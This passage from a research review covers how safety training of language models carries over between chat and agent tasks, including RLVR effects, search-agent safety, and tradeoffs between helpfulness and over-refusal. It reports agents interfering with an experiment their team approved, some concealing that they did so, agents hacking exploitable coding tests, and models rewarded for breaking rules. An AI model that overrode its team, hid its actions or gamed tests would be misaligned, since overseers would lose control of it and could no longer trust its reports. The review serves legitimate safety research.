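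They left the user's message unchanged. The tools didn't help with the request, and a human was always present in the conversation, so the model was still only chatting. Even so, its behavior in the honeypot tests improved faster during training when the mixture included these prompts.

How much this helped is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misbehavior, whereas in their results they describe it as a small but significant improvement in the rate of learning. Their discussion doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts.

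The effect may occur because a model can tie a behavior to the context in which it learned it. If the model earns rewards for refusing only in conversations with a short system prompt and no tools, it may learn to refuse mainly in such conversations. Inoculation prompts use the same tendency so that an unwanted behavior stays confined to training. In safety training, the developer wants refusal to spread to other contexts, so the training contexts should vary.

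In a second reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model on harmlessness prompts. Three versions had already been trained on the constitution documents, and two of those had also been trained on more carefully written chat examples. The advantage from the documents and the better examples lasted through reinforcement learning. The rewards also favored good behavior, so this was a weak test of whether the advantage lasts.

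### Safety training on agent tasks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give more general reasons to expect a gap between chat and agent tasks. They compare a model that answers questions about a scenario with an agent that is actually in it, and find four differences:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire might state in a few sentences that the company will retire the model tomorrow. An agent would have to infer this from an email, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
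- **Outputs:** The model picks one of a few described options, while the agent can issue any command its tools allow.
- **Interactions:** The agent's surroundings respond to each action, and it has to react to the result.
- **Processing:** The software around the agent structures its planning and reasoning.

They mainly criticize safety testing, but they argue that alignment training has the same problem. They call both their reasoning and the evidence preliminary. The advice data is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, since training on chat changed how the model acted with tools, at least in simulated tests.

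Training directly on agent tasks is an alternative, but it was rare until recently. *AgentAlign* (2025) describes few earlier attempts. In one prominent attempt, ToolAlign, the instructions were mostly requests for information and left out "write operations", such as sending an email or downloading software.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, training Qwen3.5-4B on 15,222 tasks with 323 tools in 16 domains. It grouped related tasks in threes: an ordinary task, a version with an attack hidden in the agent's environment, and a malicious request. Reinforcement learning alone preserved more of the model's ability to do ordinary tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, but gave worse results on safety and over-refusal. Combining the two improved safety while keeping general performance.

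### Training without safety prompts

A developer may also take a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it on prompts that include none. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics or code. They gave 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections to Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and compared the models' responses before and after RLVR.

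After RLVR, harmful answers became 3.2 percentage points less common on average. In two models that other developers had trained to imitate written reasoning, they became about 25 points more common. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety, but its effect varied somewhat, as the results on the largest collection (1,000 prompts) show.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers |
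|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% |

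The large improvements came from a mathematics model that had answered most of the unsafe prompts harmfully, so it had little refusal behavior to lose. The instruction-tuned models, which refused more often to begin with, stayed the same or got slightly worse. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is probably too large to be sampling noise, although its results barely changed on the four smaller collections. RLVR still harmed safety much less than imitation did, but the imitation runs also used different data.

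Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Group the possible answers to a prompt into kinds, and let g be the probability that an answer of a given kind earns the reward and s the probability that it is safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each kind by w = exp(g/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The average safety therefore changes by

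Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the mean use the starting model's probabilities. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This formula treats each prompt separately. During mathematics training, the verifier never scores an answer to a harmful request, so refusal can change only through the weights that all prompts share. The formula omits that effect, so the case for RLVR's safety depends on the experiments. Their result differs from the loss of abstention described in an earlier section, because training on mathematics problems directly discourages abstention but doesn't reward harmful answers.

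None of these tests involved tools. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models to answer ordinary factual questions with a search tool. Under normal conditions, the trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before, with scores less than one point apart. But when both the trained and original models were made to search before they could refuse, the trained ones behaved much less safely. This happened in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

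Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward. The original models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. Training rewarded correct answers, which are easier to find with a search that closely follows the question. Training a search agent to succeed can therefore make it less safe even if every training prompt is harmless, because the habit it learns can be unsafe on other prompts. A developer who tested refusal only under normal conditions could have missed the change.

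The researchers then added a reward penalty based on patterns in the network's internal activity that accompany harmful searches. Within 200 training steps, the penalty restored safety to its original level without reducing accuracy. All the training prompts were still harmless questions, although the researchers had used 600 harmful instructions beforehand to find the patterns.

### Helpfulness training after safety training

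Many agent tasks carry risks even when the request is legitimate, so refusal is often the wrong response. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 such tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

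All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted before finding out what they needed to know. He then trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. He used direct preference optimization, not reinforcement learning on the models' own rollouts.

To measure how much safety training survived, he calculated

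(S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

where S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The average was 84%, and the figures for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived on average.

Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. The original models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness with one of his two evaluators, so training them for helpfulness alone had little room to show an effect. Both stages also used the same tasks, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the preferences while keeping the prompts the same, not the effect of removing safety prompts from the set.

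Across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful (R² = 0.77). Plaut's models showed the same tradeoff when trained for both at once, even though the data included answers from models that scored highly on both. A model could do well on both by gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options without acting. However, there were far fewer training examples for the combined goal.

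### Why safe conduct may be harder to generalize

A developer can't train an agent on every task it will be given. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behavior carries over to new tasks less well than task skill does, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

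They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A controller pushes a system toward a goal, and the task determines how much each deviation costs. An unsafe controller ignores the risk of disturbances, while a safe one prepares for the worst. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the rule that assigns the best controller to each task. This is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. If L is large, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so the solution to one reveals less about the other. Under certain conditions, they show that

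L(safe) ≥ α³ / [a(2 + 4b²/r)] × L(unsafe).

Here a limits how strongly the system's state carries over from one step to the next, b limits the strength of the controller's actions, and r is the lowest cost of an action. The factor α, at most 1, measures how much these extremes coincide in the same part of the system. If α, b and r are all 1, the guaranteed ratio is 1/(6a). This is 3.3 when a = 0.05 but only 0.67 when a = 0.25, so the theorem doesn't always show that safety is harder. In the simulations, however, L was consistently larger for the safe controller.

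They also trained two kinds of agent to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One kind flew a simulated quadcopter to a target, and the other, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, handled customer records in a simulated browser. The table shows each agent's error, meaning how much its actions differed from its teacher's. Errors can be compared only between agents of the same kind.

| Agent and teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
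|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records, unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the unsafe one. Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The safe teacher, GPT-5.2, had the safety rules in its prompt, but the description of the student's input lists only the task, the web pages and the earlier commands. If so, the student had to infer the rules from examples. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent can try actions and learn from the results, might generalize differently.

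More capable models also fail in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) notes Anthropic's progress on the original blackmail tests but describes four new kinds of failure. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. It had scored 0% on Anthropic's earlier tests of agent misbehavior, so a perfect score on one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee good behavior in another. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one partly against these two models, so the rates don't measure how often such behavior occurs in real use.

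### How far rewarded misbehavior spreads

Limited generalization can also keep bad behavior from spreading to other kinds of prompts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short written constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of its rules on a particular kind of prompt. The models learned the rewarded misbehavior, but it stayed mostly within that kind of prompt. This is partly because the same runs penalized harmful answers to plainly worded requests.

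A control run replaced the harmful prompts that carried the reward with benign ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Harmful answers then rose only to about the level of the original gpt-oss-20b, so most of the effect came from rewarding those harmful prompts rather than from further reinforcement learning alone.

Good behavior rewarded in chat also didn't carry over to coding tasks. In a separate run on coding tasks with exploitable tests, Khursheed and colleagues mixed in single-turn questions about the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations. These questions made up about a quarter of the training text, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models still hacked the coding tasks as often as they did without the questions. The researchers suggest that rewarding rule-following in agent tasks might work better.

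On tests of agent misbehavior like Anthropic's, two of the three constitution-trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, even before any training that rewarded misbehavior. Such training then made the scores slightly worse. These results contrast with the success of Anthropic's advice data, but the two experiments differ in model, example content and training method. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the constitution, so small differences between their models may be due to chance.
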